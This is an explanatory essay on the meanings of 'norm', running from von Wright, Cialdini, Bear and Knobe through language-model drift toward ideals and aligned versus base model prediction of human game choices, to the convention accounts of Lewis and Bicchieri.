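# Norms as what a community treats as standard, and the difficulty of encoding them for AI

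## What "norm" and "normative system" mean

A norm is a standard of conduct that a community requires of its members, such as stopping at a red light, keeping a promise, lowering one's voice in a library or thanking one's hosts after dinner. A normative system is a set of norms that belong together, such as a country's traffic law or a profession's etiquette, along with whatever determines how they apply and which prevails when they conflict. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and psychologists have long studied norms. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) now study them too, because a machine that works among people has to meet the expectations those people have of one another.

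On one account, norms are regularities that an observer could find and count in what the members of a community do, expect, approve of and punish. If so, an outsider, and perhaps a machine, can learn a community's norms by watching it for long enough. The standard worry goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that no description of what is the case implies anything about what ought to be. The matter is hard to settle partly because English uses "norm" both for these regularities and for what people ought to do.

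### What is usual and what is required

"Norm" comes from the Latin *norma*, a carpenter's square, and Merriam-Webster's *Norm* dates its first known use in English to 1674. A carpenter uses a square to check whether a corner is true, and that standard doesn't depend on the angles corners usually have. But the word has also come to mean whatever is typical. The American Heritage Dictionary's *Norm* (2022) gives the examples of a neighbourhood where families with two wage-earners are the norm and a man who violated the norms of his community. A family with one wage-earner in that neighbourhood is unusual, but that alone doesn't violate a community standard.

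The two senses mix when people turn an average into a standard, as with growth charts for children. From the 1970s, health workers used a chart that described how samples of children from a single country had grown. According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Child growth standards*, a 1993 United Nations review led by WHO concluded that they needed a chart of how children everywhere should grow. The researchers who produced it still measured children, but they chose healthy ones from well-off neighbourhoods in several countries, with nothing known to hold back their growth. That choice depended on a judgement about health, which averaging could not have supplied.

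Statisticians mostly use "norm" to mean the average or typical value, while sociologists usually mean something that a group demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines social norms as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies, and it rejects the view that a norm is just a recurrent pattern of behaviour. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this is not a social norm, because they would do so whatever others did. A norm can also exist without a matching pattern of behaviour. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik, a people of Uganda, hunted alone so that they would not have to share what they caught. An observer would have counted few acts of sharing, even though the norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone.

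Lawyers typically use "norm" to mean a rule that some authority has laid down. In *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright compared the laws of a state with the laws of nature. An astronomer corrects a law when a planet departs from it, whereas the police correct a driver who departs from the speed limit. Von Wright added that the authority sometimes changes the law instead, to suit what people are like. In ethics, "norm" often means a principle that is supposed to hold whether or not any group accepts it.

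AI researchers have inherited all these uses, plus one from mathematics, where the norm of a vector is its length. New World Encyclopedia's *Definition* also lists a sense particular to philosophy and computer science: a sentence that commands, permits or prohibits. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) analyzes how one program might check the output of another. Onnes sets aside both the statistical norm and the objective principle, and uses "norm" to mean a principle that a particular group accepts, together with facts about whom it applies to and when. In one of Onnes's examples, a program that recommends treatments is trained on patient data from several hospitals. It may get good results overall and still have to adjust its recommendations to the protocols of the hospital that installs it. Another example is a program that decides on loans, whose training data need not contain any answer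 to what would be fair.

Much current work on machines and norms concerns language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training is a base model. An aligned model has had further training on people's preferences, such as their judgements of which of two answers is better.

### Legal, ethical, social and cultural norms

Norms differ a good deal in where they come from and in what happens to people who break them.

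| Kind | Example | Who makes it | Who knows it | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | Do not exceed 50 km/h in town | A legislature or other authority | Anyone who looks it up; lawyers know the details | Police and courts |
| Ethical | Keep your promises | Disputed | Most adults, who may disagree about hard cases | Conscience, and other people's blame |
| Social | Do not stand too close to someone you are talking to | Nobody in particular | Members of the group, who often could not state it | Whoever is present, with a frown or a step back |
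| Cultural | Thank your hosts when the meal ends | The community, including its dead | People who grew up there | Other members, who may excuse a foreigner |

The cultural example comes from von Wright, who observed that his own country, Finland, had this custom and that English-speaking countries did not. Social and cultural norms are not sharply divided, and "cultural" mostly indicates that the norm helps to distinguish one society from another. Neither kind has to be written down. Setman and Kelly (2020) list the distance people keep in conversation and the rule about which side of the road to drive on as norms of a community, and they note that such rules can guide behaviour whether or not a law enforces them.

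Von Wright classed legal norms as prescriptions. An authority issues them to certain people, announces them so that those people know what it wants, and attaches a threat of punishment. Customs also put pressure on people, but no one announces them. He described them as "anonymous" prescriptions whose only author is the community, including its past members. Someone who breaks the law may become an outlaw, while someone who ignores custom becomes more of a stranger, like a child who will not join in the other children's games.

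Ethical norms are marked "disputed" in the table because they fit this scheme badly. If they are prescriptions, von Wright asked, who gave them, and to whom? Some people answer that God did. Others treat moral norms as advice about the means to an end, such as happiness or the general welfare, and then have to say which ends are good. He found neither answer adequate, and he was also dissatisfied with the view that moral norms are a class of their own. He did not think they could be reduced to law either. Contract law enforces many promises, but the principle that one should keep one's promises is not the sum of the laws that support it.

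### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists have separate names for the two senses of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that research on norms had produced mixed results partly because researchers conflated the two. They are easy to confuse because people commonly do what they approve of, but they influence people for different reasons. Descriptive norms influence people because what everyone does is some evidence of what is sensible, while injunctive norms do so because someone who does what everyone disapproves of can expect a sanction, meaning any penalty that others impose for breaking a norm, from a frown to a fine or expulsion.

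They could separate the two by studying littering, which most people disapprove of and many do anyway. Their first study watched 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital's parking garage. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, and they had put a handbill under every windscreen wiper, with no bin in sight. On the littered floor 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean one. In some cases an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the state of the floor. The rates were then 54% on the littered floor and 6% on the clean one. When the accomplice merely walked past, they were 32% and 14%. Disapproval of littering in the wider society presumably stayed the same throughout, while visitors' behaviour changed with the evidence of what other people did.

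The evidence is weaker for Cialdini and colleagues' prediction that people would litter least after seeing someone litter a clean place, because the single piece of rubbish would make them notice how clean the rest was. Littering fell from 14% to 6%, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither was a fall from 18% to 10% in their second study, where they left one handbill on an otherwise clean path in an amusement park. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to drop more. Appeals to approval seem to work in more settings. In the later experiments in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering in clean and dirty places alike, while drawing attention to the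 descriptive norm had a much less general effect.

Both terms can also refer to what people *believe* others do or approve of, and the belief may be false. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

Cialdini and colleagues define injunctive norms loosely. They define an injunctive norm as what most others approve or disapprove of, but they also write that injunctive norms "specify what ought to be done". A survey can establish what most people approve of, but it is much less clear that it can establish what anyone ought to do, because a majority can approve of something wrong. So an injunctive norm, as psychologists measure it, is a fact about people, like a descriptive norm.

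### A norm and the statement that it exists

In *Norms Language and Truth*, a later chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright distinguished two uses of the sentence "You may park your car in front of my house." The speaker may be giving permission, in which case the words create the permission and, like "Open the door," are neither true nor false. Or the speaker may be telling a visitor what the parking regulations are, and may be wrong about them. This second use is a norm statement (von Wright wrote "normative statement"), a true or false report that a norm holds.

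The wording of a sentence does not settle whether it describes or prescribes. Von Wright quoted the Finnish constitution, which in his day stated that the president assumes office on 1 March after the election. The sentence's function was to bind the president, though it looks like a description of presidential habits. Such sentences are very common in the text that programs learn from.

Von Wright also noticed that "Why?" has two different answers here. If someone asks why they may park in front of a house, the answer is that a regulation permits it, and one can check that the regulation exists. If they ask why there is such a regulation, the answer has to mention the aims of whoever made it, but neither answer shows that the regulation is good.

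He thought that mixing up norms and norm statements had produced at least one spurious puzzle. Many philosophers accept Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". An officer orders a soldier to swim across a river, and the soldier cannot swim. If it follows that the soldier has no duty to cross, it looks as if a fact about his abilities has yielded a conclusion about what he ought to do, which Hume said could not happen. In *Norms and Existence* von Wright replied that the inference runs from one factual claim, that the soldier cannot swim, to another, that no such norm exists for him. Hume's gap stays where it was. (Von Wright admitted that he adopted Kant's principle because it made for a useful concept of a norm, and that he had not proved it.)

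A norm statement about a law may be true simply because a legislature issued the law. Lennart Åqvist, discussing the work of the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, observes that such a statement may only record that an authority issued a norm, without prescribing anything. Risto Hilpinen says more generally, in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, that the system of norms to which such a statement refers makes it true. For example, "You may turn right at a red light" is true of the traffic law in some places and false of it in others, so no one can check the statement without knowing which place the speaker means.

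In a normative system, some norms qualify or override others. Traffic law, for example, contains a speed limit, an exemption for ambulances and a rule that an officer's signal overrides the lights, and someone who knew only the speed limit would misjudge many cases. Logicians define a system more strictly, in terms of what follows from a set of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares social norms to a grammar, which separates the acceptable from the unacceptable although no one designed it. The comparison suits customs better than statutes. It also suggests that a complete list of norms may be hard to make, since von Wright remarked that the rules of grammar are always growing and that it may be impossible to say exactly what they are at a given moment.

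### A road with four numbers

Suppose a road has a limit of 50 km/h, drivers average 57, most road users think anything up to 60 is acceptable, and the police act from 61. The word "norm" could refer to any of these four facts.

A statistician might say 57, which is the usual speed in the sense of an average. That does not show that most drivers exceed the limit, because a fast minority can pull an average up. A lawyer will say 50, and will add that a driver doing 57 has broken the law whether or not anybody stops her. A resident advising a newcomer would probably say 60. A driver who cares only about fines would also say 60, but for a different reason. If the police began to act from 55, that driver would slow down, while the resident might still think 60 acceptable and call the new policy unfair.

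The average speed is a regularity in how people drive, the shared opinion is a regularity in what they approve of, and the police threshold is a regularity in what gets punished. The legal limit of 50 looks different because one finds it by reading a regulation, not by counting anything. Someone who holds that all norms are regularities has to reply that the limit also depends on a pattern, since officials and drivers treat certain texts as law and ignore others.

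If there is also a school, and children cross where drivers see them late, perhaps nobody ought to go faster than 30. In that case, the right speed does not appear in the regulation, the traffic counts, the survey or the instructions to the police. The limit of 50 is still a norm. The philosopher Arto Laitinen points out that even a bad norm, one that people have no reason to follow and ought to change, sorts conduct into acceptable and unacceptable.

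The thesis to test is that norms are regularities in what a community treats as standard. What a community treats as standard includes more than what its members do. It can treat 60 as the standard speed by expecting it, tolerating it and frowning on anything above it, even if few people drive at exactly 60. The road shows why any test has to separate what is usual, what the community requires and what is right. Traffic counts show what is usual. The community's law sets the limit on this road at 50 and its opinion sets it at 60, so a driver who asks for "the norm" has to say which she wants. The thesis's defenders and critics disagree most about whether she could learn the right speed from any regularity.

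## What is usual and what is thought ideal

The average speed of 57 km/h on the road with four numbers is a statistical fact about its drivers. A value is statistically normal in a group if it lies where most of the group's values lie. Statisticians can make this exact with the mean (the total divided by the number of cases), the median (the value with half the cases on either side) or the mode (the most common value). Medical laboratories usually give a range instead, such as the middle 95% of results from a sample of healthy people. By that definition, one healthy person in twenty has an abnormal result, so a doctor has to find out by other means whether anything is wrong.

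### How the average became a standard

Astronomers in the early nineteenth century knew that repeated measurements of a star's position would differ slightly. They took the mean as the best estimate and treated the scatter around it as error. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, applied the same mathematics to people. In the 1840s he studied a published list of the chest sizes of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers and observed that the sizes scattered around their mean much as repeated measurements of a single chest would. He concluded that there was a human type, the average man, and that actual men differed from it by accident. He also took the average man as a model of what is beautiful and good.

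Averaging measurements of a star's position makes sense because the star has one true position. The 5,000 chest measurements came from different soldiers, so their mean does not estimate a true chest size that each soldier ought to have had.

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who trained as a doctor, thought Quetelet had the explanation backwards. In *The Normal and the Pathological*, which began as his 1943 medical thesis, he argued that a trait becomes common because it suits the way a population lives. Average lifespan, for instance, depends partly on what a society does about hygiene and dangerous work, so a doctor can't treat it as the natural human lifespan. Canguilhem thought health was the ability to cope when conditions change, which an average doesn't measure.

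The historian and philosopher Ian Hacking traced the modern use of "normal" to French medicine of the 1820s, where it meant the opposite of "pathological". In *The Taming of Chance* (1990) he described how Auguste Comte then extended it from bodies to societies. For Comte, the normal state was good, and a society that had left it should return. Hacking contrasted him with the Victorian statistician Francis Galton, who regarded the average as mediocre and wanted to improve on it. Both men could call the same thing normal, because the word can mean either what is usual or what is good. Hacking thought this ambiguity gave the word much of its power, since a speaker can use it to cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" without noticing.

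### What people call normal

If Hacking was right, what people consider normal should depend on more than what they think is average. Bear and Knobe tested this with four studies in *Normality* (2016). For the first, they recruited 92 people online and divided them into three groups. One group guessed the average amounts of 20 things, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Another gave the ideal amounts, and the third gave the normal amounts. Each person answered only one kind of question, so nobody could compromise between an average and an ideal they had just given.

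People put average viewing at 4.00 hours, ideal viewing at 2.34 and normal viewing at 3.03. The table lists five more of the items. Its last column, from the second study, gives the amount that people considered neither large nor small.

| Item | Average | Ideal | Normal | Neither large nor small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 | 3.83 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 | 5.49 |
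| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.81 | 67.67 | 51.97 | 35.54 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 | 23.03 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 | 10.00 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 | 624.82 |

The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 items. Bear and Knobe would have expected this for about a third of the items by chance. Cheating on taxes was one of the six exceptions, since people thought the normal amount was slightly higher than the average. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six were exceptions again. They accept that something besides the average and the ideal must also affect what people consider normal.

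People might have a purely statistical reason for calling three hours normal. Suppose nine people watch three hours of television a day and one watches thirteen. The mean is four, but most of us would say that three is normal in that group, regardless of how much television we think people should watch. Many of the 20 quantities are probably lopsided like this, with a few people far above the rest. When the ideal is below the average, this explanation and Bear and Knobe's both predict that the normal amount will be below the average too. Only the four items whose ideal is above the average can distinguish the two explanations. The normal amount was above the average for exercise and vegetables, which favours Bear and Knobe's explanation, but below it for books and cleaning the house. Bear and Knobe also mention the median and the mode as possible influences.

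Their last study deals with this much better, because it controlled both the average and the ideal. The researchers invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars for a second each. Each stagnar had a grade from A to F for how good it was for hunting. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the researchers picked the best length at random for each participant. Participants then adjusted a slider to make a picture of either a normal stagnar or an average one.

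The normal stagnar was longer when the average was longer (a coefficient of 0.23) and also when the best length was longer (0.32). The best length was set at random, so a lopsided distribution cannot explain the second effect. People had not simply misremembered the lengths either, because those who made an average stagnar moved slightly away from the best length. Together, the average and the best length accounted for only 15% of the variation in people's answers, and fewer than half the answers lay between the two.

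The other measures give mixed support. In the second study, 101 people rated amounts from "very small" to "very large", and Bear and Knobe calculated the point at which an amount was neither small nor large. They expected ideals to affect this point because of findings like one by Egré and Cova. When half the children in a story died in a fire and half survived, people agreed more readily that many had died than that many had survived. In Bear and Knobe's study, ideals had only a tiny effect on what counted as large, with a coefficient of 0.04 compared with 0.97 for averages. This may be partly because the amounts people rated were always centred on the average.

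When Bear and Knobe asked for size ratings of stagnars instead, the best length had a clearer effect. They disclosed that they had found no significant effect after 150 participants and then recruited more. This makes a false positive more likely, though only very slightly by their correction.

Ideals mattered more in the third study, where 542 people rated descriptions of things such as dogs, salads and grandmothers. The grandmother rated most average loved her grandchildren but sometimes got grumpy and wanted to be alone. People rated a sweeter grandmother, who knitted and told stories, as a better example but less average. Ratings of how average the descriptions were explained half the variation in how typical people found them, and adding ratings of how ideal they were raised this to 87%. However, one of the three questions that measured typicality used the phrase "good example", which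 may invite people to evaluate.

An ideal in these studies is only what respondents think best, not what their community requires. People wouldn't disapprove of someone for watching three hours of television, even though the ideal is 2.34. A good stagnar is one that is good for hunting, which has nothing to do with morality. So the experiments show that "normal" is an unreliable guide to frequency, but not that people build their community's norms into the word. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia has found a similar mixture of the usual and the ideal in judgements of what is "reasonable", an important word in law. A researcher who asks residents for the normal speed on a road may get a figure lowered by their views on road safety, and can't tell by how much without also measuring the traffic.

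### From common to good

What people see others do also influences what they think is right. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (Lindström et al., 2018) reports nine experiments in which people judged generous and selfish behaviour in a group, and the researchers varied how common each kind was. People judged both kinds as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common. They also judged common behaviour faster. In the paper's simulations of populations whose members followed this heuristic, moral norms tended to stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly.

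Part of what their participants did is defensible. They thought selfishness deserved less punishment when it was common. This could be justified, because if everyone else in a group keeps their money, anyone who shares may be exploited, and that gives people an excuse for not sharing. But participants also judged selfishness to be morally better when it was common, even though being common does not make it any better for the people who lose by it.

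Children make an even simpler inference, from what people do to what they should do. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, told children aged 4 to 13, and adults, about two imaginary groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the berries typical of Glerks, though no one had told them there was a rule about berries. Younger children disapproved more than older ones. Bear and Knobe also cite experiments in which a child watched an adult confidently do something, and then protested when someone else did it differently.

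Bear and Knobe suggest that such children form a single idea of what is normal for Hibbles, which doesn't yet separate frequency from propriety, rather than first recording how often Hibbles eat the berries and then deriving a duty from it. Their evidence doesn't rule out that people store averages and ideals separately and combine them when asked what is normal. The children's responses can also be explained without either theory. When a whole group in a child's life does something the same way, there often is a rule, and adults often enforce it. A child who guesses that Hibbles have a norm about berries is making a reasonable guess that a norm statement is true, which doesn't require thinking the norm is a good one.

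### Drift in language models

Language models learn from text whose writers already mix the usual with the ideal in this way. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model picks one of many possible answers, its answer similarly drifts from what the model gives as the average towards what it gives as the ideal. Their preprint, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024, revised April 2025), sets out the method in detail.

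For each topic they asked a model three questions in separate conversations. With television, these were the average number of hours a person watches in a day (*A*), the ideal number (*I*), and simply the number of hours a person watches in a day (*S*, for sample). They defined drift as

$$\alpha = (A - S) \times \mathrm{sign}(A - I)$$

where the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. Drift is therefore positive whenever the sample departs from the average in the direction of the ideal. Dividing it by the distance between *A* and *I* allows comparisons between hours, dollars and percentages.

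GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours of television, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25. The sample is 0.11 hours below the average, or about 7% of the 1.51-hour distance from the average to the ideal. In an earlier experiment, people gave 3.38, 1.63 and 2.87 hours for the same three quantities, which put their sample 29% of the way to the ideal.

Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 such questions about 500 topics. They set aside 10 that failed and 46 where the average equalled the ideal. The sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the remaining 444 topics, or 68%. If samples fell on either side at random, the figure would be around half.

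The result looks much weaker beside the table in which they give GPT-4's answers on 36 topics from the earlier study of people. These are some of the rows:

| Topic | Average | Ideal | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 |
| Dollars to cheat on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Percentage of students cheating on an exam | 67.30 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Times to swear in a day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 |
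| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 |

GPT-4 put the average daily calorie intake at 2,400, but its sample was 3.70. Of its 36 samples, 24 lie between 2.5 and 4, whether the unit is calories, dollars or hours. The wording of the request or the way the researchers extracted the numbers may have caused this, but an ideal can't have. Yet an answer near 3 counts as drift towards the ideal whenever the ideal is 0 and the average is higher, and GPT-4 gave an ideal of 0 for 19 of the topics. By this formula, GPT-4's samples drift on 24 of the 36 topics, while a program that answered 3 to every question would score 26.

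The same answers undermine a second finding. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared GPT-4's drift with people's, topic by topic, and found essentially no correlation (−0.02). They infer that the model's ideals differ from human ones. But samples that hardly depend on the topic would not correlate with people's drift even if the model and the people had identical ideals.

The 304 of 444 comes from a larger set of topics, and the total doesn't show how many of those answers have the same fault. Even if none do, many of the ideals are presumably lower than the averages, as they were in Bear and Knobe's list, so any general tendency to give low numbers would look like drift. The same problem affects the medical case that Sivaprasad and colleagues use as a warning. They asked a model to play a doctor and estimate recovery times from lists of symptoms, and 26 of 35 estimates fell on the ideal side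 of the average. But the ideal was shorter than the average in 30 of the 35 cases, so a model that was merely optimistic, or inclined to small numbers, would have produced much the same result.

An experiment with an invented hobby avoids these problems. Sivaprasad and colleagues told GPT-4 about "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, with a mean of 45 and a grade beside each figure. In one condition more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a control condition the mean earned the best grade. They asked the model to pick a sample number of hours, 100 times in each condition. The samples averaged 46.7 when more was better, 36.5 when less was better and 45.0 in the control. The model also reported the average correctly every time, to within about a tenth of an hour. A habit of answering 3 could not produce these results. Nor could a general preference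 for low numbers alone, because the samples rose when more hours earned better grades, though they rose much less than they fell, so such a preference may have contributed. The samples did not shift significantly when the grades were random or absent.

This is good evidence for a narrower claim, that an ideal given in the prompt shifts the number a model picks. "Pick a sample number" is ambiguous, and a reader who had just seen a hundred grades might take it as an invitation to pick a good one. But Sivaprasad and colleagues tried other wordings, including some that told the model not to favour the better grades, and the shift persisted, so the effect is fairly robust. It remains to be shown that ideals a model absorbed in training shift its answers about television or tax in the same way.

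On the 500 topics, 73% of samples from the largest Llama 3 base model fell on the ideal side, compared with 78% from the aligned version. In other pairs from the Llama families, the aligned version also had the higher share. If the measure is reliable, the pull toward the ideal is already present after training on text, and training on people's preferences strengthens it. The project page for *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) lists the origin of the ideals as an open question, but it also advises engineers to treat a model's raw answers as opinions "with a moral tilt".

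### Predicting what people will do

Having models predict real decisions is another way to test whether preference training pulls them away from the usual. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same organisation. The test used 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. The players bargained over a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to believe a seller, or played simple games in which both players choose at once. Each model received the rules and the history so far, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject". In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human choices won.

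The researchers excluded a pair of models from a type of game if either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers, or if both predicted poorly. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons, and aligned models won 22. Base models still won about five times as often when both models received plain text, and also when both received the format designed for the aligned model, so the format of the question doesn't explain the result. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help.

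The order reversed when there was no history. Across 2,416 games that people played only once, aligned models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. Aligned models also won 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries, which involve no other player. Even in the longer games, aligned models did better at bargaining, haggling and judging sellers in the first round, but lost from the second round on. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 at first and then lost 82 to 4.

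Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment gives models a "normative" bias, but they use the word in two senses. Sometimes it means the cooperative and fair conduct that people approve of when they rate a model's answers. Elsewhere it means what a theory of rational choice recommends. These can conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games they used. Each of two players can cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone, is for both to defect. People who approve of fairness and cooperation would presumably prefer that both cooperate.

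The direct evidence concerns rational choice. In the one-shot games, the predictions of aligned models correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. Human choices correlated with it at 0.62, which helps explain why aligned models predicted those choices better. The lotteries also bear more on rational choice than on morality. In one, a player chooses between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). The first is worth $6.80 on average and the second $5.80, so the first is the rational choice for someone maximising expected money, but neither is kinder or fairer.

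For the longer games, where the base models' advantage is so large, the explanation based on approved conduct is inferred from how alignment works. Raters reward cooperation, so a model trained on their ratings should underestimate how often people bluff and retaliate in games. That is plausible, but we can't tell from win counts in which direction the aligned models erred. They may instead have become worse at using a long history. Shapira and colleagues point out that aligned models cannot simply be worse at everything, because they win elsewhere, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms are possible. The human decisions also may not generalise fully, because all the opponents in the longer games were language models or strategies derived from one, and participants either did not know this or knew only that it was possible.

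The contrast between "normative" and "descriptive" also obscures the fact that people often enforce norms by retaliating, which Shapira and colleagues count as a departure from norms. Suppose that in the last round of bargaining a player rejects a tiny share of the money, so that both players get nothing. She may be acting out of spite, or she may be giving up her share to punish an unfair offer. A model that predicts she will accept matches rational choice theory, and may even match the judgments of raters who dislike conflict, but it fails to predict how a norm of fairness works among the people who hold it.

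## Conventions and social norms as shared expectations

Several philosophers and social scientists define norms by what people expect of one another. For example, a player who gives up her own money to punish an unfair offer expected better of her opponent, and she probably believes that other people would have too. These writers agree that a norm is more than a pattern of behavior, but they disagree about what else it requires. Five of their accounts differ on how to classify four ordinary cases: carrying umbrellas when it rains, driving on one side of the road, queuing for a bus, and following a rule that most of its followers privately dislike.

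### Matching what others do

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and have more than one way to do this. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, meet on a narrow road. In each cell of the table, the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
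| Ann keeps left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann keeps right | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right. Each is *strict*, because a driver who switches alone does worse. Ann can't tell from the payoffs alone which side to choose. If she thinks Ben will keep left with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 2*p* from keeping left and 2(1 − *p*) from keeping right, so she should keep left when *p* is above 1/2.

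Now suppose the cars handle better on the right, so each driver gets 3 when both keep right. Ann should still keep left if *p* is above 3/5. So a whole country can keep driving on the worse side because each driver correctly expects the others to do the same.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri quotes Lewis's full definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book on norms. A regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if, in almost every instance:

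1. almost everyone conforms to R;
2. almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform to R;
3. almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform to R, provided that almost everyone does;
5. there is an alternative, R′, incompatible with R, and almost everyone would prefer that any one more person conform to R′ if almost everyone conformed to that.

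All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. It excludes carrying umbrellas, since someone who wants to stay dry has no reason to leave hers at home just because everyone else does.

Lewis thought that conventions are usually norms as well. A driver who crosses to the wrong side of the road acts against her own preferences and those of everyone she meets, so other people have grounds to blame her. Lewis thus derived a kind of "ought" from preferences and expectations, though it applies only to people who have those preferences.

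Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for ordinary drivers. Bicchieri argues that once a convention is in place, it is enough for each person to expect the others to follow it. But people must still form that expectation from past cases, and no two cases are exactly alike. A driver who has only seen people keep left on main roads has to decide whether a farm track is the same kind of situation. Lewis saw that a convention depends on people making such inferences in similar ways.

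### When people would rather not comply

A driver who knows which side of the road others use wants to use the same side. People are less willing to follow many other norms, because these require them to wait their turn, return favours or share. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules of this kind, which apply in mixed-motive games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain if they cooperated.

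Bicchieri's definition concerns a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

- **Contingency:** the person knows that R exists and applies in S.
- **Conditional preference:** the person prefers to conform to R in S, provided that she has (a) the *empirical expectation* that enough of P conform, and (b) the *normative expectation* that enough of P expect her to conform. For some people, (b) has to include the belief that the others also want her to conform and may punish or reward her.

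On Bicchieri's definition, a norm exists if enough people prefer to follow a rule on the condition that others follow it and expect them to do the same. People follow the norm only if enough of them also believe that this condition is met. Suppose every official in an office would refuse bribes if he thought his colleagues refused them and expected him to refuse too, but everyone has seen the others take money. A norm against bribery can exist in that office even though everybody takes bribes.

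She doesn't say how many people are "enough". She thinks individuals have different thresholds, and that the amount of deviance a norm can survive has to be discovered case by case. This is sensible, but it makes it hard to show that a norm does not exist, because someone can always suggest that people would conform if they expected a little more conformity from one another.

Bicchieri explains cooperation by saying that the norm changes the game. Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about money will defect, whatever she expects the other to do. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and thinks the other will too, ranks the results differently.

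| Result | Money for the player | Value to a norm follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 0.5 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

Bicchieri gives only the order of preference in the last column, and 0.5 is one of many values that fit. Between two norm followers, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, so they face a coordination problem much like the drivers'. If a norm follower thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* to her and defecting 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*). She should cooperate when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

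Each defection a player sees should lower *p*, and eventually she will start to defect too. Bicchieri points to experiments in which people cooperated often at first but much less once some players defected. Bicchieri's model predicts this, but players who were only learning that defection pays would produce a similar decline. A better test would change what players believe about one another while keeping the payoffs the same.

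Bicchieri also defines "descriptive norm" differently from Cialdini and colleagues, who use the term for whatever most people do. In her sense, people must prefer to follow the rule *because* they expect others to follow it, though they need not think anybody requires it of them. Wearing a miniskirt was a descriptive norm in the 1960s, since most women would not have worn one unless others had. Wearing a winter coat in Pittsburgh is only a shared habit, since people would wear one whatever their neighbours did.

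Bicchieri's sense is narrower in that respect but wider in another, because a descriptive norm can exist without anyone following it. "Walk on the left of the pavement" and "walk on the right" are both descriptive norms in a city if enough people would walk on whichever side they saw others using. She defines a convention as a descriptive norm that people do follow, in a coordination game where anyone who departs from it alone does worse.

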